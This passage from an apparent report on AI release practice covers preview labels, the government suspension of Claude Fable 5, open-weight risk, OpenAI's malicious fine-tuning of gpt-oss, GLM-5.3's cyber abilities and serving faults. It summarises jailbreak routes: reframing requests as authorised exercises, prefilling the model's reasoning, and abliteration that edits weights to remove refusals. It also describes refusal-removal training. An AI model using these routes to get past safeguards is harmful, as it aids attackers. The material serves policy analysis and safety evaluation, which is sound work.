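The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* repeats Mistral's prediction of "large and rapid improvements in the weeks and months to come". Such improvements are good for customers, but they make the preview a weak check before the irreversible release of the weights, because the published version may differ from the one previewed. Mistral could have run the preview until mid-October, stopped training, and used the remaining two weeks to test the version it was going to publish. Press reports of the launch gave a release date for the weights but did not mention any test result that would have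 delayed the release.

The Large 4 preview also affected customers who had avoided previews. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on October 31 and named Large 4 as the replacement. Mistral's policy allows a replacement to be a preview, and the changelog still listed Large 4 as one on October 22. Customers using Large 3 because it was stable might therefore have had to test Large 4 before it was stable.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, previewed V4 Pro in April 2026 and reportedly released it officially in August. The model may have changed between the two releases even though its name stayed the same. If DeepSeek published the weights both times, matching root hashes would show that they were identical. Comparing the hosted models' answers can reveal large changes but can't prove that nothing changed.

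Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, reportedly tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously as "Ox Alpha". Anonymity can make feedback fairer, because users judge the answers without knowing whose model wrote them. It also prevents users from looking up the developer's safety tests or deciding whether they trust the company with their data. A developer could publish an anonymous model's root hash when the test begins and later reveal which named model it belongs to. Without such a record, users couldn't tell whether Z.ai trained the model further before release, even if it truthfully announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

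### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its public release. On June 12, 2026, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

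The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) says the technique got the model to identify certain software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic excluded everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With such a check, it might have kept the models running for Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls. Collecting proof of nationality from millions of people would create its own problems, especially for privacy.

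The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a stronger classifier to recognise the reported technique, and said it blocked more than 99% of attempts. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed both the old and the new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. This approval was effectively a new condition for release, but we can't tell from CAISI's involvement or the 99% figure what result the government required. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block others.

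Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. The government still let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, four days before it cleared Fable 5. This makes sense if vetting users can partly replace safeguards on the model.

Anthropic argued that the danger had been small. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos, vláda USA dostane přednostní přístup* lists eight other models that could produce the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could have used another model to get the technique's results, so suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those results from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. The government may also have worried that similar techniques would unlock more dangerous abilities, which is hard to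 judge because the letter lacks detail.

Anthropic objected more broadly that nobody could release a frontier model if every narrow jailbreak led to a withdrawal. This is persuasive, since OpenAI also expects some jailbreaks of Astra to survive. Withdrawal should depend on how serious the jailbreak is. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to help developers and governments decide how urgently to respond. If they had agreed on one before June, the government and Anthropic could at least have argued about where this case belonged on it.

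Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to future models with national-security implications, so officials can check their safeguards before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Early access could prevent another sudden suspension if officials raise their objections before launch.

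Anthropic changed the classifier but not the underlying model, so only results for the whole service needed updating. The stricter classifier blocks more legitimate coding and debugging requests, and the service sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when this happens. A company that compared Fable 5 with another model in early June should still repeat the comparison on its own work.

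Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by InfoCom, calls access to such models conditional infrastructure. He warns that buying the same model through several cloud providers would not protect a business from an order against the model's developer. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers who had already tested one of them could switch to it. The retailer could also test a substitute in advance, preferably from another developer.

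### When anyone can use the preview

Critics of preview labels can reasonably object that a widely used preview is still a public release. Mistral promotes its public previews and charges full price for them. Warning users that a preview might change does not protect a hospital from someone who uses the model to attack it.

A developer can withdraw or quickly fix any model it hosts, whether or not it labels the model a preview. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days of launch, and it added a new classifier to the model without calling it a preview. The label mostly changes what the developer promises customers about notice and stability. Those promises matter to a business planning its software, but they do little for other people whom the model might harm.

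The critics are therefore right that a model needs the same capability tests and safeguards before a preview open to anyone as it does before general availability, whether or not the law treats the preview as a release. A developer can still use the preview to answer questions about speed, price or minor faults, since those mostly affect people who chose to try it.

The objection is weaker for an invitation-only preview like Mythos Preview, because restricting access can reduce misuse if the developer vets applicants and notices when an approved account behaves suspiciously. As the developer admits more people, vetting provides less of the protection, so the safeguards have to provide more. The developer should therefore hold a new gate review before each large expansion, even if the model is still labeled a preview.

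Mistral could withdraw its preview only until it published the weights. Journal du Net quotes Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, presenting this as an advantage, because cutting off access is much harder once copies of a model are all over the internet. That protects customers from a sudden shutdown like the one Fable 5's users experienced, but it also means that neither Mistral nor a government could switch off every copy if a new jailbreak were discovered.

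## Publishing open weights, which cannot be recalled

Because Anthropic controlled access to Claude Fable 5, it could suspend the model in June 2026 and later restore it with a stronger classifier. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have posted a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

According to AISI, a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect and stop misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Classifiers that block harmful answers run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Users can also train the weights further, whether to remove refusals or for harmless reasons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests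 often miss the damage.

Open weights have benefits beyond protecting users from a sudden shutdown. Some safety research, including AISI's, requires them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents, because guardrails on US frontier models had blocked its requests for help.

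A publisher therefore has to test both the model as shipped and the most harmful version that a capable user could make from it. For example, the retailer's team trained version 12 on customer conversations, and language models can memorise parts of their training data. A hosted service can filter names and addresses out of version 12's answers. Someone with the weights could skip the filter and try millions of prompts to recover those details, so version 12 could be unfit to publish even if it passed every test for customer service.

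### Private, gated and public repositories

Hugging Face lets publishers choose among three access states for a model's files.

| State | Who can download the files | What the state verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The owner, or members of the owner's organisation | That the account has permission |
| Gated | Logged-in users who accept the publisher's conditions and share their username and email address | That an account accepted the conditions and, if the publisher reviews requests by hand, that someone approved it |
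| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

Gating gives the publisher a list of accounts that it can warn about a fault. It doesn't establish who is behind an account or what they will do with the model. Removing someone's access or making a public model private again only stops further downloads from that page.

A single leak can make a gated model public. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with approved researchers. The weights leaked online in early March. Anyone who gets a leaked file can use it without having an account or accepting any conditions.

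The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have the files. If each of 50 approved users independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. With 1,000 users it would be about 63%. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a publisher should finish its worst-case tests before sending the weights to any outsider. Until then, outside testers can use a hosted copy, although they can't test the effects of further training unless the developer runs it for them.

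### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The attacker could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement-learning methods.

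The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

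Testing only the shipped model would be a mistake because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below the High threshold in both fields. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

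| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional hacking challenges | About 3 points worse | Not compared |
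| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The extra cyber training achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals couldn't help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would probably alert the owner of a live system, but someone searching public source code for flaws could make them without being noticed.

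OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The evidence is fairly good, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. The result is still an estimate of the worst case, which a better attack could exceed. For instance, the cyber training data contained no real-world unknown flaws, and the researchers ran the model as an agent with fairly simple software. They also tested a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which uses the released version, puts o3 first on the tacit-knowledge test as well. The discrepancy is small, but a publisher should repeat at least the closest results on the exact weights it intends to release, because it can't correct them afterwards.

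### What the outside reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked METR, the researcher Daniel Kang and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. For example, it added more training data on faulty protocols and a new protocol test whose questions were not available online.

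OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- Let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- Drop the test on published protocols from its thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
- Measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that hosted models refuse to give. OpenAI said hosted models rarely refused its test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

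The third reply is accurate about the tests, but it also shows a weakness in them. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, which is why hosted models answered them. A real attacker could use a hosted model for the innocent-looking steps and an open one for the rest. Testing that combination would need questions that hosted models refuse, and those are harder to write and share safely.

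### Added risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and also how much danger it would add to what attackers could already download. The second quantity is called marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Withholding a model protects almost nobody if equally capable models are already public. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk. They had not fine-tuned the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That bias makes gpt-oss's added risk look larger, which strengthens their conclusion.

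However, stronger open models appeared while OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. SecureBio had found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began its evaluation. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI added them to its comparison. OpenAI says these newer models were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The release became easier to justify because other developers had published more capable models, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

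If every publisher accepts a small increase in risk over the best public model, the increases can add up to a large one over a series of releases. The retailer's 2-point margin for replacing models has the same problem, but the retailer could go back to an older version. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that risk can build up this way and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their comparison with o3 partly does this, since o3 was below a threshold that doesn't depend on other developers' releases.

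Withholding a mid-range model often achieves little if a rival will publish a similar one next month. This is a much weaker reason to release the leading open model, because nobody else has yet made its abilities available. A month's delay may also be worthwhile if defenders use the time. The sensible rule is to set a fixed limit on absolute risk and apply it even when the marginal risk is small. Someone has to choose that limit, and publishers have a reason to set it high because it would restrict their own releases.

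### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published a set of rules for open-weight releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge a release on four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* is where and under what controls people will run the model. Once the weights are public, this could be anywhere.
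- *Threat source* is who or what could cause harm. The authors distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model makes possible without its safeguards, including after a well-resourced attacker has trained it further.
- *Societal resilience* is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through faster software repairs or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

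A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. An open-weight model should therefore reach that threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. The kinds of attacker also depend on one another, because once a professional team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users can download it.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones.

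| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict or stage access, for example through a hosted API or approved downloads |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a serious danger | Suspend the release and reassess |

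A publisher must retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or form of release. Moving unchanged weights from a developer's own API to a public download is a change in the form of release. The model artifact and root hash stay the same, but the earlier safety results relied on controls that no longer exist.

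The framework also says that many safeguards don't last. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge. They regard filtering hazardous material out of the original training data as one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate what the model never learned. But filtering can't stop an attacker from giving the model that information in a prompt, and it doesn't always work well. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training and found no clear effect on its biology scores.

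The framework's main weakness is that its four dimensions have no units or stated weights, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and still put it in different zones. The framework also recommends lighter checks for models much less capable than the strongest closed ones. This saves effort on harmless releases, but as closed models improve, models as dangerous as those that get full checks today will qualify for the lighter ones. The red lines are meant to prevent that, so they need to stay fixed.

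Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes models and would have to follow these rules. Their experience is valuable, but the company also gains if readers accept its release process as good practice. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example, stating that Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It cites Z.ai's post of August 14, but that was two weeks before the weights came out, so the post can show only what Z.ai planned, not that it completed the evaluations.

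### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered hosted access through its API and coding products, according to SemiAnalysis, so the partners may have had a separate tier with fewer restrictions.

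In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai had also trained the model on cyber tasks, so it must have expected some improvement. All the gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training on the same base model. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so they are a natural baseline for measuring GLM-5.3's marginal risk.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) |
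|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

The added risk looks modest on CyberGym, the first test, and large on the other two. A publisher that had chosen only CyberGym could have argued that GLM-5.3 added little risk. The baseline, GLM-5.2, also posed a risk. In July, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not prevent it from helping to develop attacks.

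Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It offered to scan other projects for their maintainers, but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the published model.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. A hosted provider can notice an attack and close the account, but nobody can do that to a private copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that even the most heavily compressed copy takes 217 gigabytes, and argues that anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid for a hosted model anyway. That is a fair point about cost, but the hosted account could still be closed. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads in the month to September 6, and listed 37 compressed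 versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Many of those downloads were probably automated or repeated, but Z.ai would have no practical way to find all the copies.

### What Anthropic found afterwards

By October 1, Anthropic had published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to invited defenders.

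GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from GLM-5.3 being about 6 points worse to 3 points better. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because ExploitBench has only 41 flaws and the models must have attempted each one several times. The result supports calling the models comparable, but not equal. ExploitBench covers only known flaws, so Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new ones. With less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer.

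The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an attack after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. The model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. Skilled researchers chose the targets and supplied public information about the flaws, so a beginner might not get the same result for $20.

Anthropic also tested how easily GLM-5.3 would help with a harmful cyber request.

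| What the researchers did | How often the model went along |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | It refused |
| Described the request as an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Used a version with refusals removed | 100% of the cases tested |

The last row shows results after abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals without a long training run. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration reduced the refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model kept broadly similar scientific ability. Other developers had posted modified versions within days of the release. The unmodified model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker can get from it.

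Anthropic sells hosted access to competing models, so it gains if governments or customers become wary of open weights. It also chose the tests. Kumari reports Anthropic's claim that the same techniques did not work on its safeguarded Claude models, but outsiders can't check the weight-editing part because they don't have Claude's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can check the GLM-5.3 findings by downloading the model and repeating the tests. CAISI also gives some independent support. On September 17 it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier.

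Z.ai's argument from August still applies to these findings. The same ability used to build the browser attack can also help a defender find the flaw first, and Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainer. The two companies disagree mainly about whether defenders will move fast enough. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Such testing would be more useful before the weights are released. CAISI's assessment came 20 days after the release.

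### What two weeks could have established

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber tools. A temporary restriction makes sense if something important changes before it ends. That could plausibly be knowledge of the model, its safeguards, or the state of everyone else's software.

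Two weeks is long enough to learn a lot about the model. Anthropic's researchers found new browser flaws with it in a day, so Z.ai's partners could have discovered how dangerous it was. They could also have learned that its refusals were easy to remove, since outside developers removed them within days. Two weeks might also have been enough for a short version of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, but Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card reports no such test.

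Extra safety training in those two weeks could have made the unmodified model harder to misuse, which has some value because many people will run it without changes. But it would have done little against someone who edits the weights. Filtering the original training data might have held up better against such edits, but Z.ai could not do that without building a new base model, and the existing one was already public.

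Two weeks is very little time to fix other people's software. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get a fix every 30 days, the rate assumed in the preview example, about 72% would still be exposed after 14 days. The list of 2,436 flaws could speed up repairs, but maintainers need time to check each report and write a fix, and users then have to install it.

In the framework's terms, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model in mid-August and as a green-zone one by the end of the month. To justify that change, Z.ai would need evidence that the worst-case risk had been acceptable all along or had fallen. Cornelißen reasonably concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and that Z.ai deserves credit for delaying at all when it usually publishes quickly.

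It is also unclear which version the published scores describe. The CyberGym score in the model card on September 6 was the same 84.5% that Z.ai had announced on August 14, before the extra safety work. That work may not have affected the score, or Z.ai may not have repeated the test. A published root hash for each version would at least have shown whether the files had changed.

### What to publish with the weights

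People who download a model can't get instructions for running it properly from its developer's server, so the files have to come with enough information to identify, use and check the model. The publisher should include at least the following.

- **Hashes.** A signed manifest should come with the files, and the model card should give its root hash beside the test results. The card should also say if any results came from an earlier checkpoint.
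- **The licence, in full.** Names can mislead here. GLM-5.3-Flash has the permissive MIT licence, but the larger GLM-5.3 has its own. Companies that sell access to it and have revenue of more than $10 billion in twelve months must first pass a security review by Z.ai. A licence gives honest users clear rules, but it won't stop an attacker. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it.
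- **A model card.** It should describe the tests on the shipped model and the worst-case tests, including how much effort the testers put into removing safeguards. It should also list the protections that users must add themselves. OpenAI, for example, warns developers not to show gpt-oss's reasoning directly to users without filtering or summarising it.
- **The chat template and default settings.** OpenAI says users must remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation for gpt-oss to work at its best. GLM-5.3 has a setting called "clear_thinking" that is off by default, and Z.ai tells users to switch it on for chat. Its reasoning effort can be low, high or max, and any other value selects max. Someone who types "medium" will therefore get the longest reasoning without an error message.
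- **Reference outputs.** These are fixed prompts with the answers the publisher got, along with the exact settings. OpenAI prints one sample input and one response for gpt-oss, which illustrates the format but would reveal few faults. A set of 50 prompts covering long conversations, tool use and refusals would be much better.

Reference outputs need a tolerance, because processors round numbers differently and even a tiny difference can change a word. The publisher can also give the probabilities the model assigned to the first few pieces of each answer, which are easier to compare than finished text. The retailer, if it published version 12, might include a question about returning an item after 45 days. A user whose copy approves the return would know something was wrong with the copy or its settings. A company buying access from another host could use the same prompts to check the host's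 service for faults.

The publisher also needs a place to announce faults it discovers later. It can't repair other people's copies, so the notice should identify the affected files by hash and explain how to test for the problem. Some users will never see the notice, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can ignore it.

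## From a published model to a deployment candidate

An open-weight model's licence may let a company run it, but the company still has to decide whether the model suits a particular job. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss can't show whether it would apply a shop's returns policy correctly, because OpenAI has never seen the policy. A developer's tests have the same limit when a model has reached general availability on the developer's own servers.

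A model artifact also needs software to run it, settings, a system prompt, and often tools and data before a company can deploy it. These additions turn it into a deployment candidate for one stated use. Suppose the retailer now wants version 12 to answer customers in its app and issue refunds of up to $50. Each addition for that use could change how version 12 behaves.

| Addition | What could go wrong | How the retailer can check |
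|---|---|---|
| Serving software | It formats conversations differently from the training data | Compare the exact text that reaches the model |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding changes close choices between words | Compare the probabilities of each word |
| System prompt | An instruction to be brief makes the model omit exceptions | Repeat the refund tests with the final prompt |
| Tools | The model refunds the wrong order | Test which tool it calls and with what details |
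| Data access | The model reads last year's returns policy | Ask questions whose answers changed this year |
| Users | Customers write longer or angrier messages than the testers did | Run trials with people like the real users |

The root hash covers only the model files, so the approval should also record the version of everything in this table. GitLab, which makes software development tools, does this for prompts. Its *Model Migration Process* tells teams moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 to write a new numbered version of the prompt, evaluate it with the new model, and introduce it gradually.

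### Comparing the served model with a reference

The retailer first needs to know whether its production servers run version 12 correctly. Its engineers can load the same files in a simple, slow program they trust and compare its outputs with those from the servers. If the retailer had downloaded the model, it could also compare against the publisher's reference outputs.

The chat template is the easiest part to compare, because both programs should turn a conversation into exactly the same sequence of tokens. The engineers should test conversations with earlier tool calls, empty messages and several languages, because a template can work on a simple question and fail on these.

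Next, they can give both programs the same text and compare the probability that each assigns to every token in it. If the reference gives token i probability pᵢ and the production server gives it qᵢ, then over N tokens:

average difference = (1/N) Σ |log pᵢ − log qᵢ|

This comparison needs a tolerance, as the comparison with a publisher's reference outputs does. A server's results can also depend on which other requests it is handling at the same time, so the engineers can set the tolerance by running the reference several times under different loads and measuring how much its outputs vary. They should record the largest difference as well as the average, because an average can hide a rare but serious error.

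The engineers also need to grade some finished answers, because a server can calculate every probability correctly and then select the wrong token.

Long conversations need their own tests. A server stores intermediate results for earlier text in a KV cache to save time, and a bug in the cache may appear only after thousands of tokens. The engineers can put an order number at the beginning, middle or end of a long conversation and ask version 12 to find it. They should also request long answers, because short ones may finish before a fault appears.

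### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

Serving software can make a model perform much worse without changing its weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

The engineer found three causes:

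- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. As a security precaution, vLLM ignores template settings that a tokenizer doesn't explicitly declare, and Kimi's tokenizer hadn't declared this one.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. The chat template expected ordinary text, so it printed the structure's code in the prompt.
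- vLLM discarded tool calls with slightly unusual ID numbers. The model sometimes copied the unusual format from earlier messages. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model sees them.

After the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to use tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this. Some of the reliability that customers attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from Moonshot's servers, and people who downloaded the weights didn't get it.

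A hash check would not have revealed any of these faults. Moonshot fixed the first two partly by changing the tokenizer's configuration and the chat template, so a company with a perfect copy of the original files would have had the broken version. After downloading the corrected files, it would need a new manifest and new tests.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Developers can also make serving mistakes with their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

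| Fault | Cause | Share affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Fix began September 4 and reached every platform by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare | Not published | Rolled back September 2 |
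| Wrong token selection | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | Not published | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The misrouting began on August 5 and got much worse on August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

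The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and caused obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the third fault. Anthropic added it because some parts of the system calculated probabilities with 16 bits and others with 32, so they could disagree about which token was most likely. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some models and batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a test that tried each prompt only once could easily miss the fault. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

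Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it introduced changes to small groups first. It says the benchmarks were too noisy, and that they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower, for instance, a 0.8% misrouting rate would reduce the average score by only 0.16 points, which is too little for a benchmark with a standard error of 1 point to detect.

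The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's change to request routing, which seemed unrelated to the quality of answers.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. The second promise matters most for misrouting, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty router. The retailer should likewise send its test questions through the app, as a customer would.

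### Moonshot's checks for hosting companies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2's performance varied among these companies and that customers had no easy way to compare them.

Moonshot's first verifier replays a fixed set of requests and examines the tool calls. It measures how often a host's calls follow the required format and how closely its decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own service. The second measure is an F1 score:

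F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. After its repairs, vLLM had a P of 82% and an R of 85%, for an F1 of about 84%.

A hosted model needs to call tools at the right times and format the calls correctly. In results from November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,703 tool calls for Fireworks, all in a valid format, and 2,108 for Parasail, of which 87% were valid. Moonshot's own service made 1,958. Fireworks' perfect formatting doesn't show whether its model should have called tools more often. Some disagreement with Moonshot's service is normal because Kimi's output is partly random. Running Moonshot's service twice and measuring how well the results agree would give a fair pass mark.

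Moonshot AI released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong settings, so the verifier first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then tests images, tool calls and long mathematical answers, which can reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A final coding test isn't public. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

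Moonshot plans to publish hosts' test results and give hosts early access to new models, so they can fix faults before customers arrive. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains if competing hosts look unreliable. Publishing most of the tests reduces this conflict of interest, since hosts and customers can repeat them. A host that knows the test questions could still handle them differently from other requests, so customers should add some questions of their own.

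### Testing a service from outside

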